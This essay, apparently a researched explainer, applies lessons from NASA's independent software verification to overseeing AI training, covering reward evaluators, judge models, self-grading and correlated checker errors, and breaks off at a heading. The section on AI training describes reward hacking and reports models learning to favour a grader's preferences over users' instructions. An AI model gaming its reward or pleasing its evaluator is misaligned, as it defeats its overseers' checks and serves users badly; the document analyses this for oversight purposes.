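# The value of evaluator independence for overseeing AI training

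## What makes an evaluator independent

Evaluator independence is the separation between those who build a system and those who judge it. An evaluator may be a person, a program, another machine or an organisation. It is independent when the builders do not control how it checks their work, who receives the result or who pays for the evaluation. Engineers in spaceflight and defence had to work out what this means in practice decades ago, because an undetected software error could kill a crew. The same issue now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where some developers train a model on scores that the model itself produces.

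Engineers check a system through verification, which establishes that it matches its specification, and validation, which establishes that it serves its intended purpose. In *An approach to Return on Investment (ROI) for Independent Verification and Validation*, a set of slides on NASA's program, Hunt (2012) expresses the difference as two questions, "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?" When a body outside the development team does the checking, the process is called independent verification and validation, or independent verification for short.

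Software can pass verification and still fail its users if its specification is wrong. In May 1992 the crew of the Space Shuttle Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite when the software that calculates the rendezvous firings, the Lambert Targeting Routine, failed to converge on an answer. It stored the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision but the limits on the calculation in single precision. The crew nearly abandoned the rescue before ground controllers sent up a value that worked. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), the written requirements had specified those precisions, so a senior engineer at IBM, which wrote the code, could say that it was "properly coded by IBM and therefore passed all preflight tests". In their inspections, according to the Council, the contractors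 mostly compared one description of a module with a more detailed one, and generally did not check whether the requirements suited the machine that would run them.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

The Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, set out three kinds of independence in a chapter of the same study, *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*. The engineers' association IEEE (2005) uses nearly the same definitions in the 2004 edition of its standard 1012. The standard is still in use, and its current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers hardware and whole systems as well as software.

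Technical independence means that the evaluator uses people who took no part in the development, forms its own understanding of the problem, and brings its own tools. The reasoning is that people close to a solution overlook its subtler errors. Both documents allow the two sides to share a tool, such as a compiler or simulator, where a second one would be impractical or cost too much. The evaluator must then test the shared tool separately, in case it hides the errors the evaluator is looking for.

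The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990 with a mirror whose final test was not independent of the tool used to shape it. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, repeatedly tested and polished the mirror, using an optical device called a reflective null corrector as the template. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), a lens in that device was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Perkin-Elmer never rechecked the device's dimensions after assembly, and relied on it alone both to guide the polishing and to verify the finished surface to the required precision. The mirror's error was ten times the permitted amount. Rodney notes in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review of quality assurance on the project, that the final test data nevertheless looked "perfect". Two other instruments did show the fault at the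 time, but staff attributed both readings to flaws in those instruments. The project had no second measurement that staff had agreed in advance to trust.

Managerial independence means that an organisation outside both the developer and the program managing the development is responsible for the check. That organisation decides which parts of the system to examine, which methods to use, what schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. It reports its findings to the developers and to management at the same time. IEEE adds that it must be free to report to management without the developers' prior approval and without pressure from them.

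The Shuttle's evaluators lacked this authority, and the Council's main example is the Lambert routine. After an earlier error of arithmetic precision, the board that controlled the Shuttle's software asked for a search for similar problems. Intermetrics, the main contractor for independent verification, built a search tool and found over 3,400 places in the primary flight software where the code mixed precisions. Before Intermetrics had examined all of them in detail, the program office limited the analysis to safety-critical functions to save money. The Lambert routine was not classed as safety-critical, so nobody studied its loss of precision closely. The Council's committee thought that Intermetrics "may well have discovered" the error if it had been free to continue. The committee made that judgement in hindsight and could not test it, but whether or not it is right, the office under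 review set the limits of the review, and the error fell outside them.

Financial independence means that someone other than the developer or its program controls the evaluator's budget. Otherwise the developer or program can divert the money partway through the work, or the evaluator may soften its findings for fear of losing it. Independent verification of the Space Shuttle's software, for example, cost $3.2 million a year, out of about $100 million for developing and assuring the software. The National Research Council records that the Shuttle Program Office planned to end this verification by October 1992. The office argued that the reduction in risk did not justify the cost. It may have been sincere, but the contractors were checking its own software.

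An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the center's director rather than to the Shuttle program, but the program funded part of its work on the Shuttle. The Council rated the outside contractors' technical independence as good but found that they had little managerial or financial independence. One contractor, Intermetrics, was slightly less independent technically than that rating suggests, because it also supplied the compiler for the flight software and so was partly checking the output of its own tool. It did, however, report several errors in the compiler's function library.

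### From the Challenger accident to a standing program

The check that the Program Office wanted to drop was a response to the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger and its crew in 1986. A presidential commission under William Rogers investigated the accident, and a National Research Council committee reviewed NASA's handling of risk in 1988. Both called for more oversight of the software and for independent evaluation of it, as did a House committee and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

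NASA was slow to set up independent oversight of its software development. In *Space Shuttle* (1991), GAO urged the agency to do so. A steering group within NASA had already reached a similar view, but GAO found that the group had met only once, in June 1988, and had dissolved before finishing its work. Shuttle officials told the auditors that the program already had sufficient oversight.

NASA then asked the Council to settle the matter, and the committee concluded in its interim report of July 1992 that the Shuttle's software process was not adequate without independent verification. NASA kept the contractors on and made their work a permanent part of the program. In its final report, the committee also recommended moving responsibility for independent verification to bodies separate from the Shuttle program and from the NASA centers that developed and operated its software. The 1988 committee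 had recommended much the same, but NASA had not acted on it for software.

NASA says its Independent Verification and Validation Program began in 1993 as a direct result of recommendations by the Council and the Rogers Commission. The dates fit the earlier recommendations better than the Council's 1993 study. Congress had appropriated $12.4 million for a center in 1991, according to SpaceNews, and construction began in Fairmont, West Virginia, in the summer of 1992, according to a NASA anniversary notice. The building opened in October 1993. Its staff started work on the International Space Station in January 1994 and on the Shuttle in 1997, eleven years after the Challenger accident. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center now administers the program, and the agency's safety office provides its functional guidance.

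### Four ways to organise the check

The Council described four arrangements then in common use, which differ mainly in how separate the evaluator is from the developer. The table shows what independence the Council thought each one preserves.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation that reports to a part of the customer not directly involved in development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
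| Modified | A separate company, with direction and money from the same managers as the developers | In part | In part | No |
| Internal | A team in the developer's own company, under different managers | In part | In part | No |
| Embedded | A team in the developer's own company, under the same managers | No | No | No |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another verifying it. The Shuttle program used both the modified form, carried out by Intermetrics and a second contractor, and internal teams at the companies that wrote the code.

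IEEE rates the modified form as more independent than the Council does. IEEE considers the evaluator fully independent both technically and financially, because the managing company sets aside a separate budget for it. The Shuttle's history favours the Council's stricter view. Independent verification had its own contractors and an identifiable cost, but the program office could still plan to cancel all of it.

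Organisations choose the weaker forms of independence because closeness to the developers has advantages. Air Force officials told the Council's committee that findings took longer to reach them the farther an evaluator stood from the developers' daily work. An internal team already knows the system and costs less. An embedded team attends the same reviews as the developers and can give feedback at once, though the Council warned that it may end up "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". IEEE lists a fifth form, "integrated", as a way to get quick feedback at a lower price. The evaluator works alongside the developers but reports to separate managers with a separate budget, at the risk of losing some of its fresh viewpoint.

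In AI, "embedded" has come to mean nearly the opposite of what it meant to the Council. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses it for outside evaluators to whom an AI company gives employee-like access to its training, testing and deployment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. An embedded evaluator in this sense works inside the company but belongs to another organisation. IEEE's "integrated" form is the closest older equivalent. The word was ambiguous even before its use in AI. NASA applied "embedded" to its entire development process apart from the outside contractors, and the Council's committee found that usage "very confusing".

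### Where evaluators enter AI training

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training relevant here, the model produces an output, such as an answer to a question or a piece of code, and an evaluator scores it. The score becomes the reward, the quantity the model is trained to increase. An algorithm then changes the weights slightly so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The evaluator may be a person who compares two answers, a program that runs the code against tests, or a judge model, a language model that the developer uses to score outputs.

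Perkin-Elmer's work on the Hubble mirror had the same structure. Polishers removed glass according to the reading from an optical test, then tested again to guide the next pass. Because the test instrument was faulty, the more closely they followed its readings, the more exactly they reproduced its error in the mirror. Training can likewise fit a model to its evaluator's errors. Unlike a mirror, a model in training sometimes also finds new ways to satisfy a faulty test. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which the reward rises but performance on the task does not improve.

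Evaluators in AI supply rewards during training, test finished models, and review how developers train their models, monitor them and respond when something looks wrong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) observes that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. It argues that such tests miss a good deal, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and because many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo Research offers itself as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument still holds up on its merits, because testing a model's answers can't reveal whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs.

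The effect of losing independence depends on what the evaluator is used for. An evaluator that supplies the reward is judging the model, and the developer normally runs it, since few people would expect a company to let outsiders control its reward. This evaluator needs to be technically independent of the model, because training won't correct a blind spot they share, and the model will learn any consistent error in the scores. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports a related effect from Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, in which models could come to favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning progressed.

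A flawed test of a finished model can let a bad model through, but as long as nobody trains on the results, the model doesn't change and someone else can measure it again. The Hubble investigators could do this in 1990 because the manufacturer had kept the null corrector exactly as the polishers had used it. They measured the misplaced lens and could explain the blurred images in detail.

When an evaluator reviews a company's practices, most of the risk to its independence is managerial and financial. The evaluator may understand what is wrong but lack the authority to investigate further, the right to publish or the money to finish. Technical skill does not help much then, as Intermetrics found.

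Some developers now use self-grading, in which the model under training, or a copy of it, supplies its own reward. The evaluator inside the training loop is then no longer separate from the model, even if outsiders still test the trained model and review the company. How many errors does independent evaluation find, and how much harm does it prevent, for the added expense and delay? When the model supplies its own reward, what do overseers lose, and how much of it can the remaining evaluators recover?

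## What trials of independent verification found about errors and cost

Few researchers have measured what independent verification of software achieves. Around 1980, NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center compared projects that had an independent team with projects that didn't, and Virginia Tech ran another comparison in 1995. Other researchers later reviewed evaluators' reports on Space Shuttle software. Most of the remaining figures are estimates of money saved, and they depend heavily on the assumed cost of fixing an error late.

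### Fewer requirements errors, at a high price

The people who ran the Goddard trial set criteria for success and then reported that they had mostly not met them. Goddard's Software Engineering Laboratory studied how a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation, wrote the ground software that supports satellites. A typical project took about 16 months and eight staff-years, and produced 57,000 new lines of code. The laboratory assigned a verification team to two projects that started in October 1979. In *Methodology Evaluation*, Page compared them with two similar projects that had no verification team and had gone into operation about two years earlier. Page worked for the contractor and had no obvious reason to make the result look bad.

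The verification team checked the requirements and the design, ran its own system tests and reported everything it found, but did not fix any of it. It averaged 1.1 full-time people and used 16 to 18 percent as much effort as the developers did. Its members came from a different part of the developers' company, so the arrangement was closest to the "internal" form that the National Research Council later described.

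The laboratory used seven measures to test the claim that an independent team finds errors sooner, when they are cheaper to fix. Several refer to acceptance testing, the last tests before the developers hand the software over.

| Measure | What would count as success | Result with a verification team |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements errors, as a share of all recorded errors | 50% lower | 84–90% lower |
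| Design errors involving several components, as a share of design errors | 50% lower | 26% and 23%, against 23% and 18% before |
| Relative cost of fixing an error once acceptance testing had begun | 20–25% lower | No change |
| Share of development cost spent on system and acceptance testing | Lower than before, ideally below the 29% average | 26.6% and 31.1%, both lower than before |
| Share of errors found after acceptance testing had begun | 50% lower | 15.6% and 17.5%, against 18.2% and 23.0% before |
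| Errors per thousand lines in operation | Below the usual 0.5–0.6 | Above it on both projects |
| Developers' cost per thousand lines | No more than the usual 1.7 staff-months | 2.2 staff-months |

The team dealt very well with ambiguous and misread requirements, which almost disappeared from the error records and rarely surprised the developers late in the project. The laboratory began recording errors formally only when coding started, so the drop fits Page's expectation that the team would settle requirements problems during design. A requirements fault troubled Endeavour's crew in 1992, when the code matched a specification that was itself wrong.

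But the finished software was no better. Design errors involving several components made up a slightly larger share than before, although Page had expected fewer of them because reviewers look hardest at the interfaces between components. Page scored the trial as a plus on the first measure, zero on the next five and a double minus on cost.

The two verified projects together cost about 85 percent more per line of code than the two earlier ones. The verification team's own hours account for only a small part of that difference. The laboratory had estimated that dealing with the team would take about 10 percent of the development effort, but the developers' cost per line was about 30 percent above the average for this kind of software. Adding the team's hours brings the total to roughly 50 percent above that average. The two earlier projects must therefore have been cheaper than usual, so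 the 85 percent figure probably overstates what verification cost.

Page blamed much of the trouble on inexperience. It was the laboratory's first attempt, "and we made many mistakes". The computers also failed every six to eight hours, and the developers lost 20 to 40 percent of their booked machine time to breakdowns and launch delays. The developers were already at odds with the requirements writers, the acceptance testers and the machine schedulers. The verification team became another adversary, and it needed time on the same computers. The manager of both teams had twice as many complaints to handle.

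Page still thought that independent verification could pay for itself on larger or more critical projects. Page estimated the threshold at ten to twelve staff-years for ground software, somewhat above the laboratory's usual eight, and at five or six for flight software, which has to be more reliable. The trial did not test these beliefs. Another account of the trial, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, also concludes that the method improved neither the process nor the product.

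The laboratory used an independent team again in 1992, as Waligora and Coon describe in *Improving the Software Testing Process in NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory*. This time the team took over functional testing and the developers stopped doing their own functional system tests, which combined two rounds of testing into one. In the earlier trial, the independent team's work came in addition to everything the developers already did, which helps explain why that trial was so expensive.

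Each side had only two projects, so an unusually good or bad team could have produced many of these differences. That explanation is least convincing for the drop in requirements errors, which was large and occurred on both projects.

### One specification, two development groups

At Goddard, the verified and unverified projects were building different products. Virginia Tech researchers avoided this problem when they tested a verification method called the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES). They gave two groups the same requirements and assigned an independent verification team to only one of them. NASA's Langley Research Center paid for the study, which *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences* (Arthur and Groener, 1997) dates to the fall of 1995.

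In each phase of development, the researchers recorded which faults the groups found and how long they took to remove them. According to the first report, *Reducing the Mean Time to Remove Faults Through Early Fault Detection* (1996), the group with the verification team found its errors earlier and removed them in substantially less time. In *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), Arthur, Groener and colleagues also reported a test of the two finished systems, in which the verified one was "substantially more robust".

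Arthur and Nance (2000) report in *Verification and Validation Without Independence* that the verified group detected errors a full phase earlier and spent half as much effort removing them. Its development process also varied less, by a statistically significant margin, and its documentation was much better because the evaluators kept pressing the developers to deal with the anomalies they had noted. Arthur helped run the study, and the paper, subtitled "A Recipe for Failure", argues openly for independent verification.

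These results are more favourable than Goddard's, but they measure only the time spent removing faults. A group can halve that time and still finish over budget. At Goddard, most of the extra cost came from lost productivity among the developers, which a record of fault-removal times would not have shown.

The study also had only one group on each side. The researchers reported tests of statistical significance, but faults made by the same group of people are not independent. A verified group that was simply more skilled, or worked together better, could have produced the same test results. *A Study and Project-Based Evaluation of the Software Engineering Evaluation System (SEES)* (1997) calls the study a quasi-experiment, a comparison without the full controls of a true experiment, and presents it as a proof of concept for a more expensive study.

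Arthur and Nance write that both groups in the Virginia Tech study had people doing verification and validation, but only one group's were independent. Of these trials, theirs came closest to testing whether independence itself mattered. The others compared an added independent team with no added team, so any benefit might have come just from having more people look at the software.

### What the Shuttle's evaluators found

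The Shuttle's records cover far more errors than either trial and involve software where a mistake could be fatal. But they are weaker evidence in one respect, because NASA never flew a comparable Shuttle without independent verification during the same years.

Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997), in *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, studied the software that updated the Shuttle's preset flight data on the day of launch. Intermetrics had independently verified the software and filed 109 issue reports. The researchers set aside nine as irrelevant or invalid and counted 695 separate errors in the other 100.

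The software had nine components. For five of them, the developers had written requirements and design documents in the usual order, so the evaluators could review each document as it appeared. They found 170 errors in these components, 88 percent of them before coding began. Some or all of the early documents were unavailable for the other four components, where the evaluators found 525 errors, only 25 percent of them before coding. Neal and colleagues concluded that independent verification is most cost-effective when it begins at the very start.

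The conclusion may be right, but this comparison does little to support it. For two of the four components, the evaluators had no documents to review before coding, so they found no errors at that stage. The researchers also sorted the components into these groups only after noticing that the results fell into two clusters. The poorly documented group had three times as many errors, and almost half of the total came from a single component. Without data on the components' size or complexity, nobody can tell whether the difference was due to late verification, careless development or more code.

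Neal and colleagues emphasized that the evaluators found only 18 errors during integration and system testing. They took this to mean that verification had already removed most of the hidden errors. But their count left out errors that the developers found, and they had no data from operation, so the low number could equally mean that the evaluators missed errors at that stage.

The researchers accepted the hypothesis that independent verification had reduced the software's lifetime cost, but they had no cost data and based the savings on earlier publications about the cost of late corrections. They acknowledged this, and also that they had not ranked the errors by severity, so a misprint may count as much as a fault that could destroy the vehicle. The study itself was not very independent. McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics, and the company's project manager, who had prepared many of the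 issue reports, also decided which development phase each one belonged to.

A later study, Zelkowitz and Rus's *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (2004), covers more of the Shuttle's software and does rank the problems by severity. It examined 777 issue reports that the verification contractor filed on the flight software between 1988 and 1999. NASA's verification facility partly funded the study.

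Most of the reports, 613 of them, concerned small problems that the crew would never see, such as documentation errors or breaches of programming style. Of the 164 more serious reports, 84 led to no change in the software. In 64 of those cases the software was correct but its description was incomplete, and in the other 20 the developers only had to run or explain a test. The other 80 serious reports led to a change or a proposal for one, and 13 of them described defects that could have endangered a mission.

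The work's annual cost had barely changed since the early 1990s, and was $3 million to $3.5 million at the end of the period. At that rate, NASA paid a little under $3 million for each potentially mission-threatening defect. That seems cheap when a crew's lives are at stake. But nobody knows how many of the thirteen defects the developers would have caught themselves, or how many would have caused a failure in flight.

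The developers found most defects without help. On the ten releases that the researchers studied in detail, the developers of the main flight system recorded 886 defects before release and 209 afterwards. The independent team filed 24 serious reports before release and 27 afterwards, about 3 percent and 13 percent of the developers' totals. The team therefore added relatively more after release, when the developers had already found most of the defects they would find. "Release" here means delivery to NASA, usually about a year before the software flew, so there was still time to correct defects found late.

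Zelkowitz and Rus also counted the most severe class of error in software that had flown. They found nine in software written before NASA introduced independent verification in 1988 and only one afterwards, in a part of the code that never ran. This before-and-after comparison can't isolate the cause. After the Challenger accident, NASA was under pressure to improve its whole approach to safety. Older code had also been open to inspection for longer. Ten of the independent team's own most serious reports concerned code that predated the program, so some of the difference exists because the team went back and checked old code. Zelkowitz and Rus accept that other improvements may have contributed, but insist that independent verification "has definitely had an impact".

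These records are a reason for caution about larger claims. The acting director of NASA's verification facility told SpaceNews that its engineers had caught 248 flaws in six years that could have caused a mission to fail. That number is possible, because the facility covers many spacecraft besides the Shuttle. But about half of the serious Shuttle reports needed no change to the software, and the number of flaws reported can be much higher than the number of failures prevented.

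### How much more a late fix costs

Almost every financial argument for independent verification assumes that errors become more expensive to fix the longer they go unnoticed. If an analyst misstates a requirement and someone notices at once, the analyst only has to rewrite a sentence. Otherwise, the mistake carries through into the design, code and tests, which all have to change once someone finds it. Page adds that people join and leave a project between phases, so whoever fixes the error late may first have to learn how the system works.

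Experts disagree widely about how much the cost of fixing an error rises the later it is found. Page's rule of thumb was that the cost roughly doubles with each phase, so that a requirements error costs 16 to 32 times as much to fix in operation as at the start. Neal and colleagues cite the software economist Barry Boehm for a factor of 100, and Wolverton for a factor of 36 by integration testing. Hunt uses a "1:10:100" rule for design, testing and operation. NASA's verification facility has used a factor of 200. The figures can be inconsistent even within a single source. Neal and colleagues also cite Boehm for a fourfold to tenfold increase with every phase, and even a fourfold increase would come to more than a thousandfold over five phases.

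In the Goddard laboratory's own measurements on its four projects, an error found in operation took about 7 to 10 times as much effort to correct as one found during coding. The effort roughly doubled from each phase to the next, much as Page's rule predicted.

These measurements support the idea that finding errors early reduces costs, but the errors found early are different from those found late. An error that every test misses is likely to be obscure and might have been hard to correct whenever it was found. To measure what early detection saves, researchers would need to know the cost of fixing the same error early and late, but a project fixes each error only once. An early fix can also be wasted if managers drop the feature before anyone uses it.

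The savings depend just as much on who would have found the error next, and when. On the two Goddard projects with no verification team, the developers and testers found about 95 percent of all recorded errors before the software went into operation. Without independent verification, then, someone on the project would probably find most errors a phase or two later, at perhaps two to four times the cost. Hunt observes that most calculations instead assume that every error the evaluators catch would otherwise have gone undetected until the software was in use.

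### From 83 to 3

NASA's verification facility used these assumptions in its 2006 annual report to claim that its work had avoided $1.6 billion of rework in one fiscal year, nearly a tenth of the agency's budget. It had spent $19 million on staff that year and claimed a return of 83 to 1.

The facility calculated the 83 by weighting each issue its evaluators had found by how many times more it would cost to fix in operation than immediately. The 794 issues from the requirements phase were each weighted at 200, for a total of 158,800. The 1,445 issues from later phases had smaller weights and added 27,705. Dividing the combined total of 186,505 by all 2,239 issues gives an average of 83. The requirements issues are about a third of the count but 85 percent of the weighted total, so the average depends mostly on the weight of 200.

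The next table repeats the calculation with other weights for the requirements issues and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Assumption about requirements issues | Weight | Average for all issues |
|---|---|---|
| All would have reached operation, at NASA's factor | 200 | 83 |
| All would have reached operation, at Boehm's factor | 100 | 48 |
| All would have reached operation, at the top of Page's range | 32 | 24 |
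| Developers would have found them during design | 5 | 14 |

The average falls to about 3 if the developers would have found every issue one phase later, including issues from later phases. The facility's evaluators would have done the same work in each case.

Even an average of 83 would not justify the claim of $1.6 billion. The weights compare the cost of a late fix with the cost of an early one, but the $19 million paid only for finding issues, and the developers fixed them out of other budgets. Multiplying $19 million by 83 gives the avoided cost only if fixing an issue early costs as much, on average, as finding it. The facility gave no figures for the cost of fixing. If an early fix costs a tenth as much as finding the issue, the same calculation gives about $160 million. The facility also counted every issue as a defect, which the Shuttle's records suggest is an overcount.

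Other estimates are more modest. Arthur and Nance report Radatz's 1981 figures, which they take from Wallace and Fujii (1989), in *Software Verification and Validation*. Radatz estimated that independent verification recovers 20 to 28 percent of its cost if it starts when coding starts, and 92 to 180 percent if it starts with the requirements. Arthur and Nance also cite Lewis, who wrote a book on the subject and puts the cost of verification at 10 to 18 percent of development cost. At 15 percent, a $10 million project would spend $1.5 million on verification. By Radatz's figures, it would recover $300,000 to $420,000 after a late start and $1.4 million to $2.7 million after an early one. Verification that started early would roughly pay for itself or do somewhat better, whereas at Goddard it lost a great deal of money.

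Later estimates vary just as much. Hunt cites a 2008 NASA study that found returns between 1.5 and 12 but no common method of calculating them. Zelkowitz and Rus cite a study by Rogers and colleagues for a return of 1.3 to 1.8 on similar NASA software, while Hunt cites the same study for a range of 2 to 10. McCaugherty, the Intermetrics employee, co-wrote that study. Differing definitions may explain some of the confusion. Hunt defines the return both as the benefit divided by the cost and as the benefit minus the cost, divided by the cost. A return of 1.5 means $1.50 back for every dollar spent under the first definition and $2.50 under the second.

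Hunt's break-even calculation assumes that verification costs 30 percent as much as development. It also assumes that fixing a defect early costs as much as writing one line of code, and that fixing it in operation costs a hundred times as much. Verification then pays for itself if it prevents three defects per thousand lines from reaching users. Hunt assumes that software normally reaches users with seven to ten defects per thousand lines, so preventing those would save two to three times the cost of verification. But if ordinary testing would have caught the defects, at a tenth of the cost of fixing them in operation, verification would have to catch thirty per thousand lines to break even. Goddard's software typically had about half a defect per thousand lines in operation. On Hunt's assumptions, verification of such software would recover at most about a fifth of its cost, even if it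 prevented all of those defects.

These calculations omit some costs. The $19 million for 2006 covered staff but not the building where they worked. SpaceRef's *NASA OIG* reports that in 2014 NASA's inspector general found that NASA had paid more than $82 million over twenty years to operate and maintain the building, although it did not own it and had no legal obligation to pay. That averages about $4 million a year, which would add roughly a fifth to the 2006 staff cost. The inspector general estimated that NASA could save up to $9.7 million between 2015 and 2018 by reducing these costs, for example by moving the staff elsewhere.

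The inspector general was concerned because the building's costs were using up money meant for verification. In fiscal 2014 NASA identified 17 projects whose software was most likely to fail or would do the most damage if it did, but it could afford to verify only 13. The teams on the other four, including the ICESat-2 satellite, had to accept the risk or find another way to reduce it. If the facility's work had saved 83 times its cost, leaving out four of the agency's riskiest projects would have been a very expensive mistake.

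### What the studies did not vary

The evidence for checking requirements early is stronger than the financial estimates. At Goddard, requirements errors fell far more than any other measure improved, and Page measured that drop without assuming anything about the cost of late fixes. On the Shuttle, close to half of the independent team's serious findings came before release, when the team was analysing requirements and the developers were still writing code. An evaluator who did not help write a specification can notice that a sentence in it has two meanings, and at that stage the error can be fixed by rewording the sentence. Arthur and Nance (1996), in *Independent Verification and Validation*, favour early checking for the same reason, though they concede that the extra cost rules out independent verification for some projects.

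None of this evidence shows which kind of independence matters. Goddard's evaluators worked for the same company as the developers. The Shuttle's evaluators worked for a separate company but were paid from the Shuttle program's budget. Researchers compared projects with and without a separate team, or teams that started early with teams that started late. None kept the team the same while changing who paid it, who chose what it examined or whether it used its own tools. None gave the developers an equal number of extra hours to check their own work, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from independence rather than the extra labour.

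## Technical independence and shared errors

A second checker is useful only if it catches faults that the first one missed, so even a skilled one adds little if it has the same blind spot. Technical independence means using separate people and tools so that the checkers are less likely to miss the same faults, though they sometimes still do.

Suppose the first checker misses a fault with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss a given fault with probability p₁p₂. The correlation between their misses, r, shows how far reality departs from this. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the two always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss is then:

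p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

The formula above follows from the definition of correlation. Each checker scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss, minus p₁p₂, and each score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, and rearranging gives the formula.

The table assumes that each checker misses 10 percent of faults.

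| Correlation of misses (r) | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

When both checkers have the same miss rate p, the last column equals (1 − p)(1 − r). Good checkers have a small p, so this value depends almost entirely on the correlation r. If both checkers halved their miss rate to 5 percent while r stayed at 0.5, the second would still catch only 47.5 percent of what the first missed.

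A less accurate checker can therefore be more useful. If it misses 30 percent of faults but its misses are unrelated to the first checker's, it catches 70 percent of the faults the first one missed. However, the formula leaves out false alarms. A coin toss is uncorrelated with the first checker and would catch half of the faults it missed, but would also reject half of the sound work. A good second checker needs reasonable accuracy as well as a low correlation with the first.

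### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Some engineers hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail in unrelated ways. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA proposed in the 1970s, several teams work separately to write their own versions of a program from the same specification. The computer runs every version and accepts the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a few moderately reliable ones make a very reliable system.

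In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

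The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Individually the programs were very reliable, as six never failed and the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight failed at once. The total was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

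Their counts of shared failures matter for choosing a checker. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all the same inputs. The Irvine program would have been useless as a check on the Virginia one, even though a stranger had written it on the other side of the country. The least reliable program, also from Irvine, failed ten times as often as the first Irvine program, but on only 36 of the 323 inputs, so it would have exposed the other 287 failures.

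About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggested that this happened because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, not because of the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. They also suggested that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes first, so the shared ones are more likely to survive. If so, two checkers' errors could be more closely related on a finished product than on an early draft.

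In their papers, Avizienis and three former students blamed Knight and Leveson's results on a "casual programming process" and classroom programmers, and called the testing inadequate and the program too small. They also cited their own study at UCLA, in which six versions had 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair of faults was identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after their first results. They pointed out that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA team had not tested for this. The UCLA specification also dictated much of the design, which left the programs less room to differ.

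Knight and Leveson are not neutral in this dispute, but their case is stronger. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, collected the same kind of data on 20 other programs for *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the group also found that the failures were not independent.

Extra versions of a program can still help a great deal. By the figures in the reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one. This difference matters most where safety rules require extreme reliability, such as one failure in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*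 that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, drawing the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

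Using different programming languages did little to reduce shared failures. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. The average is a little misleading, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures and voting removed its unusual errors. Voting could not remove the mistake that many programs shared, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

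*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 224 programming problems and twelve mostly older models. A vote among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 27 percent when all three programs came from the same model. Asking the models to reason step by step or to be unconventional made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, where a second opinion would be especially useful.

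### Judge models from different developers

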